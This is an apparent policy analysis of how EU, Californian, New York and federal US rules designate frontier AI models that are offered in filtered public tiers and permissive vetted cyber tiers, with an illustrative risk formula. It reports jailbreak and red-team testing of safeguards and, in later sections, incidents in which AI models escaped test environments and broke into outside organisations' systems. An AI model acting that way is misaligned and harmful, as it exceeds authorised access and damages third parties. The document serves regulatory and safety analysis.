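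A provider might argue that a model with 150 customers is used too little to pose a systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk gives this argument some support, since it requires a significant impact on the EU market and lists reach as one possible cause. But the definition also accepts actual or foreseeable harm to public safety or security as a cause, and a few users could do a lot of harm with a strong hacking model. The reason a model has few customers also matters. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* treats Anthropic's restriction of Mythos to vetted partners as a way of mitigating risk. If the Commission agrees, the restriction is not a ground for exclusion. A provider whose powerful model had failed to sell would have a better case, at least until sales improved.

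The Commission can amend the thresholds in its automatic test to reflect how a model reaches users. Recital 111 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that thresholds could take account of the number of people a model may affect or the way a provider places it on the market. The Commission's research centre has also published an external study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). The present threshold does not distinguish between public and vetted releases, but a future one could.

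### Which version the EU wants tested

Once a model has the status, the provider must evaluate it, which again raises the question of which version to test. The main guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic has signed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must give independent outside evaluators free access to a model's most advanced versions, including variants with minimal safety constraints, unless equivalently safe models are available.

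This is close to a requirement to let outsiders test a helpful-only version. A signatory that showed evaluators only its filtered product would have trouble meeting the commitment. The commitment is part of the Code's rules on monitoring after release, so it does not decide which models have the status.

The Code also expects signatories to respond when access changes. Each signatory sets trigger points for lighter evaluations, which can depend on how many users have access to the model or what it can do for them. A signatory must repeat the full risk assessment if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, or if use of the model changes substantially. Suppose Anthropic had judged the risk of Mythos acceptable because only the operators of critical software had access to it. Opening it to hospitals and universities would call that reasoning into question, and Anthropic would have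 to redo the assessment even though the weights had not changed.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capabilities that testers may have missed and for users who may get around the safeguards. For the public tier, the second allowance is similar to the one the public-tier rule would make for determined users, but the EU requires it after the model has its status, when judging whether the provider has done enough.

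A signatory to the Code of Practice must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before placing the model on the market. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition of the full text, shows that one report may cover several models if readers could not understand the assessment of one without the others. A provider that described its public and permissive versions as separate models could therefore still cover both in one report. The Code also commits signatories to protecting a model against theft until they publish its weights or securely delete them. If all the tiers use the same weights, a thief who copied them would face even fewer restrictions than the least-restricted customers, because the outside filters would be gone.

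The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties for general-purpose models, including through fines, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients. It could use such a request to find out which version of a model a company's evaluators tested, and it could evaluate the model itself if the answers were inadequate.

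Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. The Commission does not appear to have published one yet. The list would help with the tier question by showing whether the Commission enters Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under one name or two. Until then, the guidelines' broad definition of a model is the best guide.

### A worked example

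A hypothetical American company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It sells a filtered version to anyone in Europe or the United States and gives a version without cyber filters only to vetted customers in the United States.

The EU's duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and selling the filtered version in Europe counts as placing the model on that market. Because the model exceeds the compute threshold, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, and the company can't rely on its filters to avoid the designation. The designation also covers the unfiltered version, which is part of the same model, even though no European has access to it.

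It is less certain how far the company must assess what its American customers do. The Act requires it to assess the model's systemic risks throughout the model's life, and defines these as risks with a significant impact on the EU market. An American customer who lost control of an account could expose a European bank to attack, so the company should include the vetted tier in its assessment. The Commission would have a weaker basis for demanding changes to a service offered only in America, particularly if the danger to Europe was remote.

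Now suppose the company has no public version and supplies the model only to vetted customers, including a bank in Frankfurt. Under the Act, a provider places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The definition doesn't require a minimum number of customers or public sign-up. Supplying the bank is therefore enough to place the model on the market, and the model gets the same status as in the first case.

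A European public body that only tests the model is harder to classify. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 but was not due to receive Mythos 5.1. Giving a model to an agency free of charge can count as making it available, but access solely for testing may not be a commercial activity. The case for counting ENISA's access would be much stronger if the agency used the model to protect EU networks under an ordinary customer agreement.

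Finally, if all the vetted customers are in the United States, the company has not supplied the model in the EU and, on the ordinary reading of the Act, has no duties there. The early months of Mythos came close to this case. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that Anthropic gave the preview version mainly to American companies, and that the Commission spent weeks trying unsuccessfully to get access. OpenAI, meanwhile, was sharing its own cyber model with the AI Office and with European businesses and governments. Supplying the model to businesses looks much more like making it available in the EU than briefing the AI Office does.

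| Who has the model | On the EU market? | Systemic-risk status |
|---|---|---|
| Public in the EU (filtered); vetted US customers (permissive) | Yes | Yes, for the model as a whole |
| Vetted customers only, including one EU business | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted US customers, plus an EU agency that only tests it | Unclear | Duties depend on whether the agency's access counts as commercial supply |
| Vetted US customers only | Probably not | No EU duties on the ordinary reading |

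CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* raises the possibility that the Act might still cover a model blocked in the EU if someone used it to hack software there. As Slaughter and May explain, the Act covers AI systems from outside the EU when people use their output inside it. But that provision refers to systems, whereas the systemic-risk duties apply to providers of models. Extending it to a criminal's misuse of an American account would be difficult. The Commission takes the view in its transparency guidelines that unforeseeable or unauthorised use alone should not bring a provider under the Act.

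CMS also suggests that Anthropic could probably have relied on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Project Glasswing probably did not involve any. This seems generous to Anthropic, because Glasswing's members were plainly using the model for real work. If a developer could describe such work as pre-market testing, it could run a vetted tier for months without the duties a public launch would bring.

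CMS notes that the Commission seems able to designate a model it has not evaluated. This power would have limited use for a model with only American customers, since the duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. It would matter more if the provider later took on European customers, because the model would already be designated.

### Versions for defence and intelligence agencies

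Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion would not cover a power company's use of Mythos to protect its network, because that is ordinary security work even if the government regards the network as vital. Nor would it cover a system that an intelligence agency shared with a civilian ministry for other purposes, since the system would no longer be used exclusively for national security.

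The exclusion refers to systems and does not mention general-purpose models. If a company gives an intelligence agency an unfiltered version of a model that it also sells to the public, the agency's system can fall outside the Act, but the company still has duties for the public model. The outcome is less clear for a model that a company builds for a defence ministry and gives to nobody else. The company would have a strong argument that the whole arrangement serves national security, and the Act does not affect EU member states' powers over national security.

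A secret version for an agency creates less difficulty in the EU than it would under a least-restricted-tier rule. The EU designates a model based on its compute and capabilities, so the Commission doesn't need to know about the agency's version to designate the model. Officials may find it harder to check whether the provider has met its duty to assess risk, because they might not know that a more permissive version was in use.

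### What counts as deployment in the United States

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute, and its main test for release is whether the developer has "deployed" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. The definition does not mention the public, so releasing a model only to a few vetted security teams that use it to fix their own software is still deployment.

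A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Mythos Preview had no public version, but if it met the compute threshold, its developer would have had to publish a report once its use went beyond evaluation.

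The phrase "substantially modified" may not cover a permissive tier that a developer adds later without retraining the model. Suppose Anthropic had launched Fable 5 in June and Mythos 5 in September. The weights would not have changed, so the company could argue that it had deployed the model in June and that lifting a filter did not modify it. If California accepted this argument, the more dangerous release would need no new report. OpenAI would find the argument harder to make about GPT-5.6-Cyber, because it retrained the model. Requiring a new report would be sensible in that case, since the large change on OpenAI's test of attack requests came with the retrained model. California could close this gap by treating a large loosening of safeguards as a substantial modification, even if the weights stay the same.

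SB 53 also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It therefore covers some staff access directly, without having to classify it as a deployment.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use of a frontier model as well as making it foreseeably available to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and compliance with the law. Giving vetted customers access would have counted as deployment, and so would employees' use of the model for ordinary work. The bill also covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. It could therefore have covered a small model specialized for hacking that might fall below the EU's threshold.

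Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The June wording therefore may not reflect what developers must do now, but it shows that a legislature can include a developer's staff by adding a few words to the definition of "deploy". Illinois's SB 315 also defines "frontier model" and "deploy", and its treatment of tiers likewise depends on whether a recipient must be a member of the public and which kinds of evaluation access it excludes.

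The federal executive order of 2 June 2026 uses another term, "covered frontier model", and puts the government's early access to such a model before its release to other trusted partners. Officials therefore have to know that a model is covered before the vetted tier opens. They cannot wait to see how a filtered public version behaves, because it may not exist yet. If a developer released the public version first, the government's access would no longer be early, whatever filters that version had.

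Because of the order's sequence, the purpose of the government's access also matters. Access only for testing would not be a deployment under a definition like California's, but an agency that uses the model to protect its own networks may well be the first outside user of the least-restricted version. The same month, the Commerce Department's letters about two tiers of one model made the treatment of such versions a practical question.

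## How risk adds up across tiers

None of these laws sets a model's status by adding up the harm expected from each of its versions. A regulator who wanted to try could start with four numbers for each access tier: how many people use it, what share of them would misuse it, how often a harmful request succeeds, and how much harm each success does. Multiplying the four gives the tier's expected harm over a period such as a year, and the model's risk is the sum over its tiers:

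- Expected harm from tier t = N(t) × m(t) × s(t) × h(t)
- Risk of the model = expected harm from all tiers added together

The formula breaks down R(v, g), the expected harm when group g has version v, into the number of users N, the malicious share m, the chance of success s and the harm per success h. The group determines N and m, while the version largely determines s and h. A request succeeds when the model gives the harmful help. The harm h depends on what the attacker then does with that help, and is an average over many attacks that come to nothing and perhaps a few that do great damage.

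In the following example all the figures are invented, and each malicious person makes one harmful request a year.

| Tier | Users | Malicious share | Chance of success | Harmful successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 100 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% | 2 |
| Vetted | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.18 |

Vetted users in the example are ten times as likely to be malicious as the public. Most of the public has no interest in hacking, while people who want help with it have a reason to apply to a program that offers it, and the checks will miss a few of them.

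The public tier contains 100 malicious people, of whom two succeed. The vetted tier contains 0.2 malicious people on average, which gives 0.18 successes. If every success does the same harm, the public tier accounts for 92% of the risk, even though the vetted version is 45 times as likely to comply. The vetted tier would be riskier only if each success there did more than 11 times as much harm.

An average of 0.2 malicious users means that in most years there are none. If people turn malicious independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 18%. Three at once would produce 2.7 successes, more than the whole public tier. The estimate for the vetted tier therefore depends on a few people, so a small error in judging applicants can change it a lot.

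Suppose the developer improves its public filters and the success rate there falls from 2% to 0.1%. The public tier's contribution drops to 0.1, and the vetted tier's stays at 0.18. The total falls from 2.18 to 0.28, so the model as a whole is far safer. The vetted tier's share of the total rises from 8% to 64%, even though that tier is no more dangerous than before.

This assumes that attackers stay in their current tier. Some of the 100 malicious people in the public tier might respond to better filters by applying for vetted access. If two of them got through, they would add 1.8 successes, offsetting nearly all of the 1.9 that the new filters prevented. Stricter public filters also give honest security researchers a reason to apply, which enlarges the vetted tier. OpenAI acknowledges that the tighter limits on its GPT-6.2 models restrict some legitimate vulnerability research, according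 to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

### What a regulator would count under each rule

Under each rule a regulator looks at only part of this sum, or at a different sum altogether.

| What the regulator counts | Public success rate 2% | Public success rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All tiers as people actually use them | 2.18 | 0.28 |
| Public-tier rule | 2 | 0.1 |
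| Least-restricted-tier rule, actual-users reading | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Least-restricted-tier rule, as-if reading | about 90 | about 90 |

The public-tier rule captures 92% of the risk when the public filters are weak, but only 36% when they are strong. A developer that puts most of its effort into the public version will therefore look better and better under this rule, whatever happens in its vetted programs.

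On the actual-users reading of the least-restricted-tier rule, the regulator leaves out the public and so misses 92% of the risk in the first case. After the filters improve, the regulator misses a smaller share, but still over a third.

Under the as-if reading, everyone gets the permissive version. The 100 malicious members of the public succeed 90% of the time, so the total is about 90, or 41 times the original sum. After the developer improves its filters, the as-if total is still about 90, which is now 322 times the real total, and no improvement in the public safeguards can lower it. It might even underestimate the risk of open release, because a permissive public version would probably attract more criminals.

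These errors change a designation only if they put the model on the wrong side of the legal limit. If the limit is one harmful success a year, the model should have the status before the filters improve and lose it afterward. The public-tier rule is right both times, but the actual-users reading is wrong before the improvement and the as-if reading is wrong after it. If the limit is 0.2, the model should have the status both before and after the improvement. The as-if reading is then right both times, and the public-tier rule is wrong after the improvement.

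### How often harmful requests succeed

Developers have published more about the chance of success than about the other three inputs. The example's rates of 2% and 90% are close to those from OpenAI's internal test of advanced cyber requests. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 2% of requests even under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% under Daybreak Red. The previous cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%.

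A regulator should therefore enter Blue and Red as separate tiers. If all 20,000 vetted users in the example had Blue access and a 2% success rate, they would add only 0.004 successes a year.

Blue access matters more for less extreme requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes an earlier version of the program in which the model refused to write a working exploit for a published flaw under ordinary access but wrote one for a verified defender. The safeguards still blocked verified defenders from getting help with credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. The chance of success therefore depends on the request as well as the tier, so a single figure per tier is a rough average.

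The scores of Opus 4.8, Fable 5's substitute, are the best available guide to what the public gets when the cyber filters work.

| Test | Public tier | Vetted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced cyber requests completed (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 2.0% under Blue, 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red |
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws (Anthropic) | 8.8% (Opus 4.8) | 88.4% (Mythos 5) |
| Steps completed towards exploiting Chrome's V8 engine (Anthropic) | 40% (Opus 4.8) | 78% (Mythos 5) |
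| Known flaws reproduced from a description (Anthropic) | 78.1% (Opus 4.8) | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Harmless responses to harmful requests of all kinds (Anthropic) | 96.94% (Fable 5) | 97.09% (Mythos 5) |

Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at triggering a flaw that somebody has already described, but it rarely turns one into a working attack. For Firefox exploits, the gap between tiers is tenfold. A regulator who tested only whether the models could reproduce known flaws, which is easier, might conclude that the tiers hardly differ.

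For harmful requests in general, the tiers are practically identical. The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is within the margin of error on Anthropic's test, which covers 16 policy areas, including violence. For harms outside the areas that Fable's extra filters cover, s is about the same in both tiers, so the public tier matters more because it has far more malicious people.

Evidence on how well Fable's filters hold up under attack varies widely. On the V8 test, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, when the model had already done some of the work. An automated attacker that Anthropic built got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks. A public bug bounty produced two successes in about 100,000 attempts, and a smaller private bounty on Fable itself produced none in 2,000 submissions.

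These rates lead to opposite conclusions in the example. With a 5% success rate, the public tier produces 5 harmful successes a year, and the vetted tier accounts for 3% of the total. With a 0.002% rate, the public tier produces 0.002 a year, and the vetted tier accounts for 99%. Both rates are imperfect inputs to the formula. The automated attacker's tasks were fairly simple, and some had legitimate uses. The bounty rate is per attempt, and many attempts were presumably made by the same people. Participants in the public contest also attacked Opus 4.8 protected by similar filters, rather than Fable itself.

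In the example, each malicious person makes only one request, but a real attacker would try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and the public tier produces about 64 successes a year instead of 2. With the better filters, which cut the rate to 0.1%, 50 tries give a 5% chance and about 5 successes a year. The vetted tier's successes rise only from 0.18 to 0.2 a year, because its malicious users nearly always succeed the first time. With the better filters, the vetted tier therefore accounts for 4% of all successes, compared with 64% when each person makes one request.

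Assuming fifty independent tries is too pessimistic, because a filter that catches one version of a request will often catch the next, and the developer may ban the account. But persistence always shifts risk towards the public tier. This is a good reason to measure safeguards as Clymer and colleagues do, by how much time an attacker needs to get past them.

Some of the Fable 5 results come in that form. The UK's AI Security Institute got answers to single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm working on Opus 4.8 with similar filters, needed five days to adapt an earlier bypass to the launch version and then got the model to exploit a Firefox flaw. Anthropic expects the filters to hold for several days against top experts. The chance of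 success is therefore close to zero for a casual attacker and considerably higher for a skilled team with a week. The average chance depends on how many of each there are.

The rate also changes between releases. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust than its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the models' refusals in response, and considers the problem partly mitigated. A designation based on the public success rate would need a new estimate for each release.

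### Access by people nobody approved

The formula leaves out people who use the vetted version without approval. A small group on a private Discord channel got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One member was a contractor for Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access about two weeks later.

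Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence of impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. That finding is about the security of the company's own computers and doesn't show what the unauthorized users did with the model.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was bound to happen. About 40 companies had approval, but he estimates that thousands of people at those companies could probably use the model. He also believes that China already has access, but the only evidence he cites is the Discord incident. His point about numbers is stronger, because N has to be a count of people, and counting approved organisations instead can give a figure a hundred times too low.

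Leaks can be added to the sum as another term:

- Expected harm from leaks = chance of a leak × malicious outsiders who get in × s × h

People who get in through a leak are probably more likely to misuse the model than approved customers are. The Discord group may have been curious, but someone who buys a stolen password probably has a use for it. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance each year of a leak that lets in 50 malicious outsiders. At the vetted tier's 90% success rate, leaks would add an average of 2.25 harmful successes a year, which is more than the public tier's 2 and over 12 times the approved users' contribution.

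One incident is not enough to estimate how likely a leak is, but it does show that a regulator applying the actual-users reading should count everyone who can reach the permissive version, including people who are not on the developer's list. OpenAI has since tightened access. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that the November model came with more identity and account checks and closer monitoring of risky requests.

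### Misuse by approved users

No public report appears to describe an approved user of OpenAI's cyber programs deliberately misusing their access. This is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because the programs are new, a company may prefer not to publicise such a case, and a malicious penetration tester's requests look much like an honest one's.

The number of users is also too small to confirm that misuse is rare enough. Suppose a program had 20,000 users and the developer was certain that none had misused it. If the true rate of misuse were one in 6,700, the group would contain three malicious people on average, but there would still be about a 5% chance of it containing none. A clean record therefore cannot confidently rule out that rate, which is 15 times the one in the example. At that rate, the vetted tier would produce 2.7 successes a year, more than the public tier.

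The size of these programs is uncertain. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*, an article partly written by AI, reports that OpenAI plans to expand access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. If a typical team has a few dozen members, 20,000 people is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI could give an exact count.

Misuse of ordinary accounts is well documented. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that the company banned for trying to develop malware, including tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. The users appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups. Reports like this show that m is above zero for the public, but not how large it is, because nobody knows how many malicious users the company failed to catch.

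No developer appears to have published an estimate of m for either tier. OpenAI may be able to produce one for its vetted users. Its safety lead, Fouad Matin, told Johnson that the company can use data from Daybreak sessions for safety purposes, including preventing abuse of its models. Without seeing any customer's work, a regulator could ask how many approved accounts the company has investigated and suspended, and why.

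### How much harm each success does

Nobody has measured h either, and the example's assumption that it is equal across tiers is doubtful. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, it said the model was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and would not beat it on every cyber test. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. According to Johnson, OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber does better than GPT-6 Astra at most security work, even on requests that Astra agrees to answer. An attacker may now get better help from the vetted model than from the public model with its safeguards defeated.

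An advantage on benchmarks still falls far short of the factor of 11 that would make the vetted tier riskier in the example. A factor that large is easier to imagine when the user works for the target. A power company employee who misuses the model already knows the network and may have a login. But the employer knows who the employee is and can investigate.

Harm per success can also rise in the public tier when a new model comes out. Infobae reports that in an OpenAI test on recent flaws in Chrome and V8, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. If harm per success rose in proportion, the public success rate would have to fall by about 41% to keep the risk the same. None of the models tested could break into a fully protected target, so the increase would mostly affect people with weaker defences.

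The relevant risk is the extra harm an attacker can do with this model, beyond what they could have done without it. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks with Fable 5, but 57% with Opus 4.8 under that model's default safeguards, and 73% with Opus 4.7. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually do. An attacker could get that level of help from an older model, so a success with Fable at the same level adds little harm. Fable's filters are valuable mainly because they block help that only the newer model can give.

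OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers may use several models at different points in an operation, usually together with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. This makes it hard to tell how much of the damage any one developer's model caused, and a regulator who assesses each model's harm separately and then adds up the results could count the same attack twice.

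Finally, some harm involves no malicious user. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations, three in all, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. All six took place in the environment of Irregular, an approved evaluation partner. In the formula, m would be zero for these runs, so the expected harm would also be zero.

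A further term can cover accidents:

- Expected harm from accidents = N × tasks per user × chance that a task harms an outsider × harm per accident

If each of the 20,000 vetted users in the example ran 100 tasks a year, and one task in a million harmed an outsider, there would be two accidents a year, as many as the public tier's harmful successes. Better vetting would do little to reduce them, because the users would already be careful and honest. The public tier would have accidents too. It would probably have fewer per task where filters block hacking work, but it would run far more tasks.

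The rate in Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500, is a poor substitute for the missing figure because it comes from tests, and customers may give the model different tasks and keep it under closer control. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked an outside company. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident so that the new model would stay within the systems a customer has authorised. OpenAI would have to measure how often the model strays when customers use it for ordinary security work.

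## The argument for judging a model by its least-restricted tier

To add up the harm from every tier, a regulator would need figures that developers have not published. On its as-if reading, the least-restricted-tier rule avoids most of that work, because it asks only what the most permissive version could do in anyone's hands. The case for the rule has three premises:

1. Laws make developers test and secure their most advanced models, and report on them, because of what those models can do.
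2. Safeguards hide some of what a model can do, and the least-restricted tier hides the least.
3. The developer supplies that tier to people outside the company, who use it for real work.

If these are all true, the least-restricted tier should apparently determine the designation of the whole model.

This argument is a reconstruction. The European Commission ties the EU's duties to capability, as do Heim and Koessler in their paper on compute thresholds, but neither recommends judging a model by its least-restricted tier. The supporting arguments about theft, wider release and avoidance are also inferred from how the tiers work, not taken from a named advocate.

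### Duties that follow capability

Security is the easiest duty to justify by capability. A criminal who steals a model's weights gets the same files regardless of the filters on public access, so the protection those files need depends on what the model can do. The European Commission's guidelines extend the EU's cybersecurity duty to the model and its physical infrastructure throughout the model's life, without distinguishing between groups of customers. The duty to test can be justified in a similar way, because testing is meant to find out what the model can do, including things the developer did not expect.

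The argument applies less well to incident reporting, because the number of incidents depends on how many people use a model and what they use it for. A mediocre model with 100 million users may cause more incidents than a highly capable one with a dozen. Someone could accept that capability is the reason for testing and security requirements and still want reporting requirements to depend partly on user numbers.

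Developers' precautions give the premise some support. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. The same requirement will cover future models of similar or greater capability. Anthropic therefore based this precaution on the model's capability and applied it even to the heavily filtered version. OpenAI may be doing something similar. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a software directory entry, relays a report that OpenAI rates that model Critical for cybersecurity, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber, although only specially approved organisations can use it. This evidence is third-hand, but if it is right, OpenAI did not give the model a lower rating to reflect its small, vetted group of customers.

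### What the safeguards hide

One of Anthropic's launch tests shows that filters can hide much of a model's capability. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is very strong at hacking. But Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks when testers set its filters to block requests outright instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. Nobody tried to evade the filters, so the result does not cover determined attackers.

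The point can be made more exactly for a single area of risk, such as hacking. Write c(t) for the capability that a tester can observe in tier t, and C for what the model can do with no safeguards at all. As long as any substitute model is weaker than the main one, as Opus 4.8 is:

- c(public tier) ≤ c(least-restricted tier) ≤ C

The least-restricted tier therefore never gives a regulator a worse estimate of C than the public tier does. This is the rule's greatest strength, and it holds regardless of how well a company vets its customers.

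But c(least-restricted tier) can still be far below C, as was probably true for biology in June 2026. Anthropic had tested its new models on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained its models for the task. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

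On launch day, no customer had a version that fully showed what the model could do in biology, because both products had their biology safeguards on and the version for biologists had not yet been released. A regulator who judged the model's biology capabilities by its least-restricted tier that day would have seen little more than the public could, even though Anthropic already considered the unfiltered model dangerous in this area.

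### Does it matter that outsiders have the permissive version?

The biology case raises the redundancy objection to the premise about supply. If the duties exist because of what the model can do, they were already justified before any biologist got access. The premise therefore seems to add nothing, and the regulator might as well measure the weights directly, which is capability-based designation.

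A defender of the rule could reply that supplying the permissive version outside the laboratory creates a new danger, because more people can misuse it or lose their passwords. That danger is real, but its size depends on who those people are and how many there are. A dozen carefully vetted users create less of it than 20,000 would. The reply therefore supports the actual-users reading, under which good vetting might keep the model from being designated at all. Someone who prefers the as-if reading cannot also rely on the danger that comes from vetted users.

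The Hugging Face incident in July makes the redundancy objection harder to dismiss. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing them with reduced cyber refusals. Because the pre-release model was not yet on sale, a rule that excludes evaluation access would have left the regulator no tier to judge, even though the model had already helped break into another company's systems.

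A related worry is that a single approved user could change a model's status. Suppose 10 million people use a filtered public version, and the developer then gives one water company a version without cyber filters. On the as-if reading, the whole model could immediately acquire the designation, and the developer would have new duties covering a public product that had not changed. Requiring a minimum number of users with permissive access would not help much, because a developer could stop at nine organisations if the minimum were ten.

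The best answer is that the water company's contract only revealed what the model could already do, so the developer should have been testing the model and guarding its weights before the contract was signed. This answer is good for testing and security, since neither duty depends on the number of users. It would not justify new identity checks on the 10 million public users, whose version is no more dangerous than before. Anyone who gives it also concedes most of the redundancy objection, because the contract then matters only as evidence of the model's capabilities.

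### Theft of the weights

Anyone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have every access tier, including any that Anthropic had not yet released. Under the public-tier rule, a developer with strong filters might have only light security duties for weights whose theft would be a disaster. Basing the designation on the least-restricted tier would at least match the security duties to what a thief would get.

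OpenAI's arrangement is a bit different because GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol have separate weights. If a thief stole Sol's weights, the model would still have the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. The thief could probably train most of them away, but would need some skill and computing power, and the result might not match GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had extra training in security work. A thief who stole GPT-5.6-Cyber could skip that retraining. By training a permissive copy, OpenAI created a second and more tempting target, though it would have done so even if it had kept the copy for its own staff.

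The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview in April does not appear to have stolen any weights. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used a contractor's login and information from a data leak at the AI startup Mercor, then built simple websites with the model. A company can close an account and inspect its traffic, but it can't do either with a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. The Decoder adds that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, so this kind of breach is not confined to models with a vetted tier.

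Theft is a strong reason to protect powerful models, but a weak reason to consider access tiers when designating them, because the weights are just as valuable to a thief if the developer has never offered a permissive version.

Distillation gives the rule's defenders a slightly stronger argument. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers, and it worries that the resulting models could lack safeguards. A rival who collected Fable 5's answers would learn little about advanced hacking, because Opus 4.8 writes the answers on that subject. A rival with access to Mythos 5 could learn much more. The danger therefore depends on which version outsiders can question, but also, again, on how carefully the developer chooses those outsiders.

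### From restricted to public release

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026 and said then that it hoped to offer models of that class to all its users once its safeguards were good enough. In June, it put Fable 5 on general sale. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) notes that access had previously been limited to organisations such as the US government. The new model cost $10 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for the Preview, and Anthropic expected users to find Mythos 5 as good as the Preview or somewhat better in most cases.

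If restricted releases usually lead to public ones, judging the permissive version as though everyone had it looks less artificial. The regulator would be forecasting the wider launch, and could have the duties in place before it happened.

However, the public got a model of the same class as the one Glasswing's members had, with the hacking filtered out. Drug discovery aside, the forecast would have been right about coding and office work, but wrong about hacking, the capability that led Anthropic to restrict the Preview. The episode supports a narrower claim, that a restricted launch may give a few months' warning of a public launch whose safety depends on new filters. Those filters can also change. Anthropic planned from the start to narrow Fable's filters, and by August it had sharply cut the biology blocks.

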